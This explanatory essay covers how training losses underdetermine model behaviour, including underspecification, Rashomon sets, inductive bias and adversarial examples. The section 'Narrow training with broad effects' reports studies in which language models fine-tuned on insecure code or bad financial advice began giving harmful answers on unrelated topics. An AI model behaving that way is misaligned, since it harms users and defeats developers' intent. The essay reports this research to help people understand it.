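# Loss functions with no preference for interpretability, robustness or privacy, and models that violate the spirit of their objective

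## What does a loss function ask of a model, and what does it leave out?

In machine learning, a loss function is a formula that turns a model's outputs and the correct answers into a single number, which training tries to make small. A larger number means the model is performing worse, according to Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is a Loss Function?*. Because the formula covers only the answers, a model can achieve a very low loss even if nobody can explain its outputs, small changes to its inputs disrupt those outputs, or it reveals details of the people whose records it was trained on. In *ML beyond accuracy*, a 2022 guest lecture at Stanford, Sara Hooker said that typical loss functions "impose no preference" for models that are interpretable, robust or private, and that a model can fulfil its objective in many ways while violating the objective's spirit. An objective is the quantity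 training optimises, whether a loss to lower or a reward to raise, and its spirit is what the designer wanted it to bring about.

### Training as a search for a low average

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters. A simple model may have two of them and a large language model has billions. The usual notation is $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The training data consist of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer, or label, $y_i$. Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss $\ell$ over those examples:

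$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. The "risk" of a model is its expected loss on a fresh example, which nobody can compute because the full distribution of examples is unknown. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2023) describes how training instead uses the average loss over the available examples, in the hope that the model that is best on those will be close to the best on new ones. This hope has a mathematical basis if the training examples are an independent random sample from the same source as the future examples. Much of statistical learning theory is about how large that sample must be.

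Developers test the trained model on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these examples that the model gets right. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the loss, which guides changes to the parameters during training, from metrics such as accuracy, which measure the finished model's performance.

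The average loss leaves out information even about a model's answers. One model might have a loss of 1 on each of a hundred patients, and another a loss of 0 on ninety-nine patients and 100 on the last. Both average 1. Holland and Tanabe warn that relying on the average leaves other aspects of performance "without any guarantee", and they survey alternatives that use the variance of the losses or put more weight on the worst cases. These criteria would distinguish the two models, but they all summarize the same list of losses, so they still omit whatever the individual losses omit.

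### Squared error, hinge loss and cross-entropy

Squared error suits tasks where the answer is a quantity. With $\hat y_i$ for the model's prediction, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

If the model predicts 23 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 20, that prediction adds $(20-23)^2 = 9$ to the total. A prediction of 26, twice as far off, adds 36, so a few large errors can dominate the total.

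The hinge loss is for sorting inputs into two categories, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. The model outputs a score $h(x)$, and the sign of the score is its answer:

$$\ell_{\text{hinge}} = \max\{0,\; 1 - y\,h(x)\}$$

For a true label of $+1$ and a score of 0.4, the hinge loss is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, because the prediction is correct but its margin is too small. A score of $-0.4$ is wrong and gives a loss of 1.4. Any score of 1 or more, including 50, gives a loss of 0.

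Cross-entropy applies when the model outputs a probability for each category. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log \hat p_{\text{correct}}$$

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. With natural logarithms, the loss is $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$. If the model had given cat only 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. Terven and colleagues count this large penalty for confident mistakes among the formula's main features. In the first case, the loss would be the same however the model split the remaining 0.3 between dog and fox.

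Language models learn from the same formula. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they output a probability for every token in their vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) takes a vocabulary of 32,000 as its example. The model then outputs 32,000 numbers at each position, and the loss depends on the probability of just one token, the one that really comes next in the training text. The loss for a passage is the sum over its positions:

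$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the actual next token, $s_t$ the text before it, and $\pi$ the model's probability. If a model gives the three tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is $0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 \approx 2.3$. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites this loss as a reward and finds that the reward is zero for every token other than the actual one. Wrong tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

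Cross-entropy loss is still central to the field. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than conventional software design. He proposes that developers compare their models by cross-entropy loss, or by perplexity, the same measurement on another scale, and use it to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures for 13 models, measured on held-out internal code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. These figures don't show whether the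 newer models are easier or harder to understand.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language models further after they have learned to predict text, turns the sign around. The model produces an answer, a checker gives it a reward, and training raises the expected reward. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) gives the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

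where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $r$ a reward of 0 or 1. A model that solves a given problem in three attempts out of four has an expected reward of 0.75 on it, and a minus sign in front would make this a loss. In the version that *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes, the checker compares the model's response with a known correct answer, which puts an output and a label back into the formula. One thing does change. The model now generates the material that the checker scores, whereas the text in next-token training is fixed beforehand.

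### Two models with the same loss

Each of these formulas takes an output and something to compare it with. Terven and colleagues likewise describe writing a new loss in Keras, a widely used software library, as a function that takes the true answers and the predictions and returns one number. So if two models $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every example in the data, then $\ell(f(x_i), y_i) = \ell(g(x_i), y_i)$ for every $i$, and their average losses are equal too. This holds for any $\ell$ that takes only those two arguments.

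An example shows how much room that leaves. A clinic has two tests for one infection, a blood test and a saliva test, and records each reading as the number of units above or below a cut-off. The "blood model" uses only the blood reading as its score, and the "saliva model" uses only the saliva reading. The two tests have always agreed in the clinic's records.

| Patient | Blood | Saliva | Label | Score (both models) | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy |
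|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | infected (+1) | +2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | infected (+1) | +1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | not infected (−1) | −1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | not infected (−1) | −2 | 0 | 0.13 |

(The last column uses the standard logistic formula $1/(1+e^{-h})$ to convert a score $h$ into a probability of infection.) Both models have an average hinge loss of 0, an average cross-entropy of 0.22 and an accuracy of 100 per cent. Evaluating them on held-out patients from the same clinic would not distinguish them either, as long as the tests still agreed.

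The clinic then sees an infected patient who takes a medicine that suppresses the saliva reading. The patient's blood reading is $+2$ and saliva reading is $-1$. The blood model correctly reports an infection, with a hinge loss of 0, and the saliva model reports none, with a hinge loss of 2. The clinic could not have told from the four records which model it had. Any weighted average of the two readings would also fit those records equally well. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training pipeline could return many models that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently elsewhere.

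### Why robustness, interpretability and privacy each escape

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are perturbed or come from a different source. Hooker, in *Model Deployment Beyond Test Set Accuracy*, the 2021 forerunner of the Stanford lecture, defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to deviations from the training set, and adds that a test of robustness needs a clear idea of which deviation it models: data from a later period, another region, another device. The blood model is robust to the medicine and the saliva model is not. The loss misses this because the medicine appears nowhere in the data. Put the new patient into the records and the two losses part company. So the omission lies in the examples, though no clinic can collect an example of everything that might change. (Statisticians also call some losses "robust". They mean that a few freak values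 in the training data do not throw the fit off, which is a different matter.)

More data would not help with interpretability, which is how far a person can understand why a model produces its outputs. A neural network with a million parameters could output exactly the blood reading for every possible patient. It would have the same loss as the blood model on any data set and be equally robust. Yet a nurse can check the blood model at a glance and could spend years trying to understand the network. Interpretability depends on the computation between input and output and on the person trying to follow it, and the loss formula includes neither.

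It is also hard to choose a number that would represent interpretability in a loss function. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that the term had no formal technical meaning and that researchers used it for several distinct things. A model might be called interpretable because a person can work through its whole calculation by hand in reasonable time, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning (as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with blood pressure above a certain level), or because people understand its learning algorithm well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution. Researchers also use the term for explanations produced after the fact, which can be useful without describing the model's mechanism. Lipton also doubts that simple types of model are inherently interpretable, because a linear model with a great many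 inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Privacy is how little a trained model reveals about any single training example, and even a full inspection of the finished model may not be enough to judge it. Suppose the clinic's cut-off for the blood test is 90, and each unit in the table stands for ten points, so the four patients had readings of 110, 100, 80 and 70. The clinic might have copied the 90 from the manufacturer's leaflet, or computed it from its own patients as the midpoint between the lowest infected reading and the highest uninfected one. The resulting models are identical, but the cut-off from the leaflet reveals nothing about any patient. If the clinic used the midpoint, someone who knows the method and knows that the highest uninfected reading was 80 can work out that an infected patient had exactly 100. Without that patient,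 the midpoint would have moved to 95, while the leaflet's cut-off would have stayed at 90. Privacy in this sense is a property of the training procedure, and differential privacy, the standard formal definition, limits how much one example may change the result. A loss function scores one model on one set of data, so it doesn't measure that change.

### Where the claim comes from

Five years before Hooker's first lecture, Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective of supervised learning, good predictions on test data, does not match what matters when the model is used. Common evaluation metrics need only predictions and true labels, so the wish for anything more suggests that those metrics do not capture everything people want. For example, a medical researcher may want to know whether smoking causes cancer, but a model can reduce its error by finding only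 a correlation. An employer wants hiring decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but can directly optimise only productivity. Lipton also cites a model from earlier work by Caruana and colleagues that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk.

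Lipton and Hooker differ in emphasis. Lipton sees interpretability as something people turn to mainly because other goals are hard to write as a formula, while Hooker counts interpretability itself among the goals that loss functions leave out.

That list changed between February 2021 and February 2022. Hooker gave the first lecture on 24 February 2021 in Stanford's CS329S, a course on designing machine-learning systems, according to the course's *Schedule & syllabus*. The slides name mean squared error, hinge loss and cross-entropy, and state that these impose no preference for functions that are compact, interpretable, fair or robust. That sentence omits privacy, but Hooker's essay in the journal *Patterns* that April, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021), includes it. The essay states that standard losses "do not explicitly encode preferences" for algorithmic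 bias, robustness, compactness or privacy. It also contains the line about the spirit of the objective, next to a remark that Hooker credits, without a reference, to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that computers "do exactly what they are told, no more and no less." The February 2022 lecture repeats both, and its list of functions for which losses have no preference is those that are "interpretable, fair, robust or guarantee privacy".

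The essay's wording is more careful. Anyone can read a formula and check that it does not explicitly encode a preference. "Impose no preference" could suggest that training as a whole is neutral. Hooker rejects that conclusion in the same essay, writing that architecture, loss function, optimiser and settings such as the length of training all "express a preference for final model behavior." For example, if you fit a curve to a handful of points and then raise the degree of the polynomial, the curve between the points changes, although the data and the loss stay the same. Researchers call the tendency of an architecture and optimiser to return some well-fitting models rather than others their inductive bias. If a clinic trained a model on its four records, the model would weight blood and saliva in one particular way, and something other than the loss would have determined that weighting.

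A property can affect the score even when the objective has no term for it. The four records above show indifference, meaning that the objective gives the same score to a model with the property and a model without it. But suppose there is a fifth patient, who is infected but whose blood sample the laboratory spoiled, so that blood shows $-1$ and saliva $+1$. The blood model's average hinge loss rises to 0.4, while the saliva model's stays at 0. The formula is the same as before and contains nothing about medicines, but there is now a conflict, because the objective gives the better score to the model that will later fail because of the medicine.

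## When many models fit equally well, which one does training return?

Many models fit the clinic's four records equally well, but a training run returns only one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how much it matters which one. They write $\mathcal{F}$ for all the functions that a given type of model can compute, and $\mathcal{F}^*$ for those whose expected loss on fresh examples is close to the lowest. A training pipeline (the data, the architecture, the optimiser and its settings) is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. This is harmless as long as those members behave alike wherever people use them. If they behave differently on data from another source, $\mathcal{F}^*$ may well contain a model that would work there, but nobody can identify it from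 held-out accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues separate this indifference from what they call structural failures, which are cases of conflict. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on data from the same source. Retraining helps to tell indifference from conflict. A defect that comes from conflict should appear in every well-trained copy of the model, so if copies with the same held-out score differ in the defect, the objective was indifferent to it.

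### One outbreak, three forecasts

The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give has only two unknown numbers. A standard model of epidemics divides a population of $N$ people into the susceptible ($S$), the infected ($I$) and the recovered. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people whom one infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

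$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

Early in an outbreak, $S$ is almost equal to $N$, so the right-hand side is approximately $(\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and from case counts in those weeks we can learn only that difference, not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

The later course depends on the product $R_0 = \beta D$, the number of people whom one early case infects in total. Infections peak when $dI/dt = 0$, which happens once the susceptible share has fallen to $1/R_0$. Dividing the equation for $I$ by the one for $S$, which is $dS/dt = -\beta (I/N) S$, and integrating from the start of the outbreak gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

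$$\frac{I_{\text{peak}}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

Three pairs of values that fit the same early data then lead to very different peaks:

| $\beta$ | $D$ (days) | Growth rate per day | 100 cases after ten days | $R_0$ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 739 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 739 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 739 | 3 | 30% |

Depending on the forecast, a hospital planner in a city of a million would have to prepare for 63,000 or 300,000 simultaneous infections. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so its form was correct, yet they still found equally good fits whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of $D$ determined which forecast the search returned. Later data would show which forecast was right, but by then it would be of little use. Epidemiologists instead use outside knowledge,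 such as estimating $D$ from measurements of the virus in patients and $\beta$ from records of who meets whom.

### Copies that differ only in their random seed

The same thing happens in models with millions of parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. On ordinary held-out photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. Any two copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs and on 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet, which shows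 familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The spread varied by test, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary accuracy would have helped little with corrupted images, because accuracy on the two had no clear correlation.

The problem affects linear models as well as neural networks. A polygenic risk score is a linear model that adds up small contributions from many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that their contributions are hard to separate, so researchers usually keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants from these clusters, using records from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. All 1,000 had similar accuracy on other British participants. Their accuracy varied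 far more on non-British participants, and their ranking in one group barely predicted their ranking in the other (Spearman's correlation was 0.135, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Variants chosen by a standard tool did slightly better than randomly chosen ones on British participants and no better on non-British participants.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even wider spread in a language task. They fine-tuned (further trained) Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs in which the subject and object swap places.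 "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks for shared words will conclude that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent; guessing would give 50.

The models that failed had been trained about as well as those that succeeded. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. If you picture the loss as the height of a landscape over all possible parameter values, the models that used sentence structure lay at the bottom of one valley, and those that matched words lay at the bottom of another of about the same depth.

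### What breaks the tie

Suppose the clinic trains a model whose score is $w_b \times \text{blood} + w_s \times \text{saliva}$, with squared error as the loss and labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The two readings are equal in all four records, so the loss depends only on the sum $w_b + w_s$, and it is lowest when that sum is 0.6. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the readings are equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same throughout training.

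| Starting weights (blood, saliva) | Final weights | Score for the new patient (blood +2, saliva −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | +0.3, infected |
| 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0.1 | +0.9, infected |
| 0, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5 | −0.3, infection missed |
| 0, 0, with saliva recorded in tenths of a unit | 0.006, 0.059 | −0.58, infection missed |

For linear models trained on squared error, starting at zero leads to the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that sum is 0.18, compared with 0.36 for a model that puts the whole 0.6 on one test. This solution depends on the units of measurement, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The last row also starts at zero, but it records saliva in tenths, which makes the saliva numbers ten times larger. Gradient descent then changes the saliva weight ten times faster, and the smallest-norm solution relies almost entirely on saliva.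 The clinic's choice of units changes a diagnosis, even though the lowest achievable loss stays the same.

D'Amour and colleagues analysed the smallest-norm solution in a simple neural network with a random, fixed first layer. Two different random first layers gave models with indistinguishable error on data like the training data, yet their predictions differed about as much as is possible for two models with that error. A small shift in the inputs, tailored to one model, tripled its error and left the other's nearly unchanged.

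Deeper networks also have a simplicity bias. They tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and often never learn the complicated ones. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) lists several examples, including findings that networks favour functions that vary slowly as the input changes and that they behave much like linear models early in training. This bias helps if the rule the designer has in mind is also the simplest one that fits.

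What counts as simple, however, depends on the architecture. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) trained networks on photographs with an extra layer of artificial pixels. A network could sort the images by recognising the objects, which is hard, or by drawing a single straight boundary through the artificial pixels. A plain fully connected network always used the artificial pixels. Two convolutional networks, the type designed for images, used them only when the artificial pattern lay in a direction to which the untrained network was already sensitive. Otherwise they learned to recognise the objects, even though this rule was more complicated and gave lower test accuracy. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports a similar dependence on architecture in a task that either a counting rule or a hierarchical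 rule could solve. For strings of brackets, for example, a counting rule would accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a hierarchical rule would accept only strings that nest properly. In the study, LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in sequence, learned the hierarchical rule every time, whereas the rule that transformers learned varied with the seed and the training settings.

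### The Rashomon set and the hope of a free improvement

Statisticians have a more optimistic way to look at the same surplus of models. In 2001 Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class whose average loss $\hat L$ is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best one, $\hat f$:

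$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \epsilon \}$$

The definition also allows a penalty for complexity on both sides of the comparison. If the best model is right 90 per cent of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model that is right at least 89 per cent of the time belongs to the set, including models that ordinary training would never reach.

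A large Rashomon set may contain a model that is more robust, private or understandable and almost as accurate as the best one. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr measure the set's size as a fraction of the whole model class, which they call the Rashomon ratio. They give conditions under which one can prove, before searching, that an equally good simpler model exists. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noisy data make such a model more likely. Hsu and colleagues cite another study that searched directly for good models among decision trees with few branches. It found individual trees in the Rashomon set that did as well on a given property as trees optimised for it. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites the same study for fairness, robustness and privacy.

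That study judged each property separately, so it doesn't show that any single tree has them all. Hsu and colleagues found a tension between robustness and privacy. A single small tree reveals little about its training data, but slight changes to its input easily cause wrong predictions. An organisation with many equally accurate trees can switch to another after an attack, but each additional tree it discloses makes the training data easier to reconstruct.

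Finding the better model is also harder than knowing that it exists. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast way to recover nearly the whole set for small decision trees, so that people can apply preferences they would struggle to write into an objective. For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues could only sample a few dozen members by retraining. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several image models together under a constraint that forced them to compute different functions. The models picked up useful features that ordinary training had missed, and a single model combining those features did better on data from new sources. But Teney and colleagues stress that accuracy on the original source is not enough to determine which model will do well elsewhere without some further assumption. So it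 is reasonable to hope for a better model with no loss of accuracy, but someone still has to decide which property to look for and how to measure it.

### Language models with the same test loss

Reizinger and colleagues argue that many different language models can fit equally well, even when they are trained on so much text that they also do well on unseen text. Suppose all the text in the world consisted of strings such as *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*. These strings follow two rules. The numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* ever follows a *b*. A model that has learned the strings perfectly has the lowest possible loss on both training and test data. Given the prompt *abaa*, which already breaks the second rule, the model could add *b*s until the counts match, or do something else entirely. No string in the text begins this way, so neither the training loss nor the test loss depends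 on what the model does. Reizinger and colleagues call the model's behaviour here non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on such strings and gave them rule-breaking prompts of eight letters. The models balanced the counts in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 seeds, whereas untrained models never did. The trained models therefore still followed the first rule to some extent, although the loss did not reward this. The researchers then trained two more versions with an extra loss term, one on examples that encouraged balancing and one on examples that discouraged it. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but scored very differently on the rule-breaking prompts.

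Hardly any prompt is impossible in real text, but many are so rare that they barely affect the average loss. If one kind of prompt makes up a millionth of the text and a model's loss on it is higher by 5, the model's average loss rises by only 0.000005. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this sort for in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. In a simplified setting where one model has this ability, they construct a second model that lacks it but whose predictions are, on average over the text, arbitrarily close to the first model's.

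Even two models that give identical outputs on every input can respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small transformer in a larger one so that both computed the same function. When Liu and colleagues trained the larger architecture in the ordinary way, it reached the same pre-training loss with different parameters, and accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10 per cent.

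### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning leaves more of a model's behaviour undetermined than pre-training does, because a small data set on one subject contains nothing about most of what people ask. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model on examples of insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before publication had found the result highly unexpected. The same paper reproduced the effect in three families of models, some with only half a billion parameters, and with data on other subjects.

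At least two kinds of model would fit a data set of bad financial advice. One gives bad advice about money and behaves normally otherwise, and the other gives harmful answers about everything. The two can have the same training loss because the data contain only questions about money. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues compared such solutions and found that the broadly harmful one is more stable and that training reaches it more efficiently.

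Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule, which sets how large each training step is over time, for one model and one set of risky financial advice. None of the 29 schedules reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* produced a model with equal or lower training loss and clearly better behaviour on other subjects. In most of their other experiments too, lower training loss went with broader misalignment. The schedules may have missed a narrow model with equally low loss, or staying narrow may require a higher loss. In the second case, the two solutions don't fit equally well, and lowering the loss conflicts with keeping the model narrow.

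Researchers disagree about why the broad solution should be easier to reach. Some think fine-tuning strengthens an "evil persona", a pattern of malicious character that the model learned from human writing. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that similarity to the fine-tuning data explains the results better. They ran 822 prompts through models before any harmful fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from the average for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. When they instead told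 a model to play an evil character, the harm in its answers was unrelated to distance.

Another language model scored the answers for harm in this study, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.6). But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also supports the dependence on surface features. It reports that training on a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of this rapid improvement disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses in the data. If Li and colleagues are right, the pre-trained model largely determines which of the equally well-fitting models fine-tuning returns, because its representations determine which prompts count as similar to the training data. The starting weights and the units of measurement had the same role in the clinic example.

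### Do larger models converge?

Language models trained with different random seeds would all make the same predictions if they matched the true distribution of text perfectly, but models of up to 410 million parameters still differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Up to about step 256 of training, the models became more similar as they learned how frequent each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart again, even though every model's loss kept falling. After that the larger models slowly converged, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models agreed closely on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare words they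 finished further apart than at the start of training, when they all gave every word nearly the same probability.

D'Amour and colleagues report comparable figures for images. Besides ResNet-50, they tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
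|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Scale improved accuracy on every test, and the share of ObjectNet pictures on which two copies disagreed fell from 51 to 25 per cent. The spread in accuracy fell for pixelated images but more than doubled for contrast and ObjectNet. The BiT copies shared one pre-trained starting point and differed only in fine-tuning, so fully independent copies might vary more.

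The objection is therefore partly right, because larger models do agree more on the inputs that make up most of the data. Fehlauer and colleagues' largest model is tiny by current standards, and today's models may well agree on rarer words too. But the argument of Reizinger and colleagues doesn't depend on size, since inputs absent from the data don't affect any model's loss.

Separately trained copies can also agree on a rule that the loss didn't favour. The LSTMs in the bracket-like task all learned the hierarchical rule, although the counting rule fitted the data just as well. Their architecture led them to the hierarchical rule every time, so a developer who wanted the counting rule would not have got it on any run, and retraining with new seeds would not have revealed that the two rules fitted equally well. Emergent misalignment looks similar. It recurs across model families and in models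 from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, so a developer can't count on a larger model or another seed to prevent narrow training from having broad effects.

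## Does ordinary training ignore robustness or work against it?

Copies of a network trained identically except for the random seed can perform very differently on pixelated photographs, so the loss must neither reward nor penalise that weakness. Deliberate changes to an input affect networks more uniformly. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained a network that recognised 93.8 per cent of the test photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. When they changed each pixel by at most 3 per cent of its brightness range, with the changes computed to mislead the network, it recognised none of the photographs. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

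Networks trained in the ordinary way generally fail on adversarial examples, whatever their seed. The training objective may conflict with robustness, so that fragile models score better. Or the networks may share an inductive bias, like the one that led every LSTM to the hierarchical rule. Either explanation would produce failures across seeds, so retraining can't distinguish between them.

### The worst case within a small ball

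Where the ordinary risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, the robust risk is the expected worst loss that an attacker could cause by changing that example's input slightly:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the input. The "ball" around an image contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most $\epsilon$.

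In the clinic example, the second patient is infected and has a blood reading of $+1$, so the blood model's hinge loss is 0. If an attacker can move the reading by 0.5, at worst the score falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.5.

Small changes can do more damage when a model has many inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. If a linear model gives each of them a weight of 0.01, shifting every number by 0.03 can move the score by $3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 \approx 0.92$. Random changes of that size would mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up.

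### When the most accurate rule is the most fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which the two risks are lowest for different models. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95 per cent of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$.

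With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta$ is 0.03, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. But averaging all 10,000 features reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$, while the mean stays at 0.03 in the direction of the label. The average therefore has the wrong sign in only about 0.13 per cent of cases, when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean.

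If an attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ against the label, each weak feature's mean moves from $0.03$ to $-0.03$, and the average of the weak features has the right sign only 0.13 per cent of the time. The same shift moves a strong feature from $+1$ to $0.94$, so its sign doesn't change.

| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |
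| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

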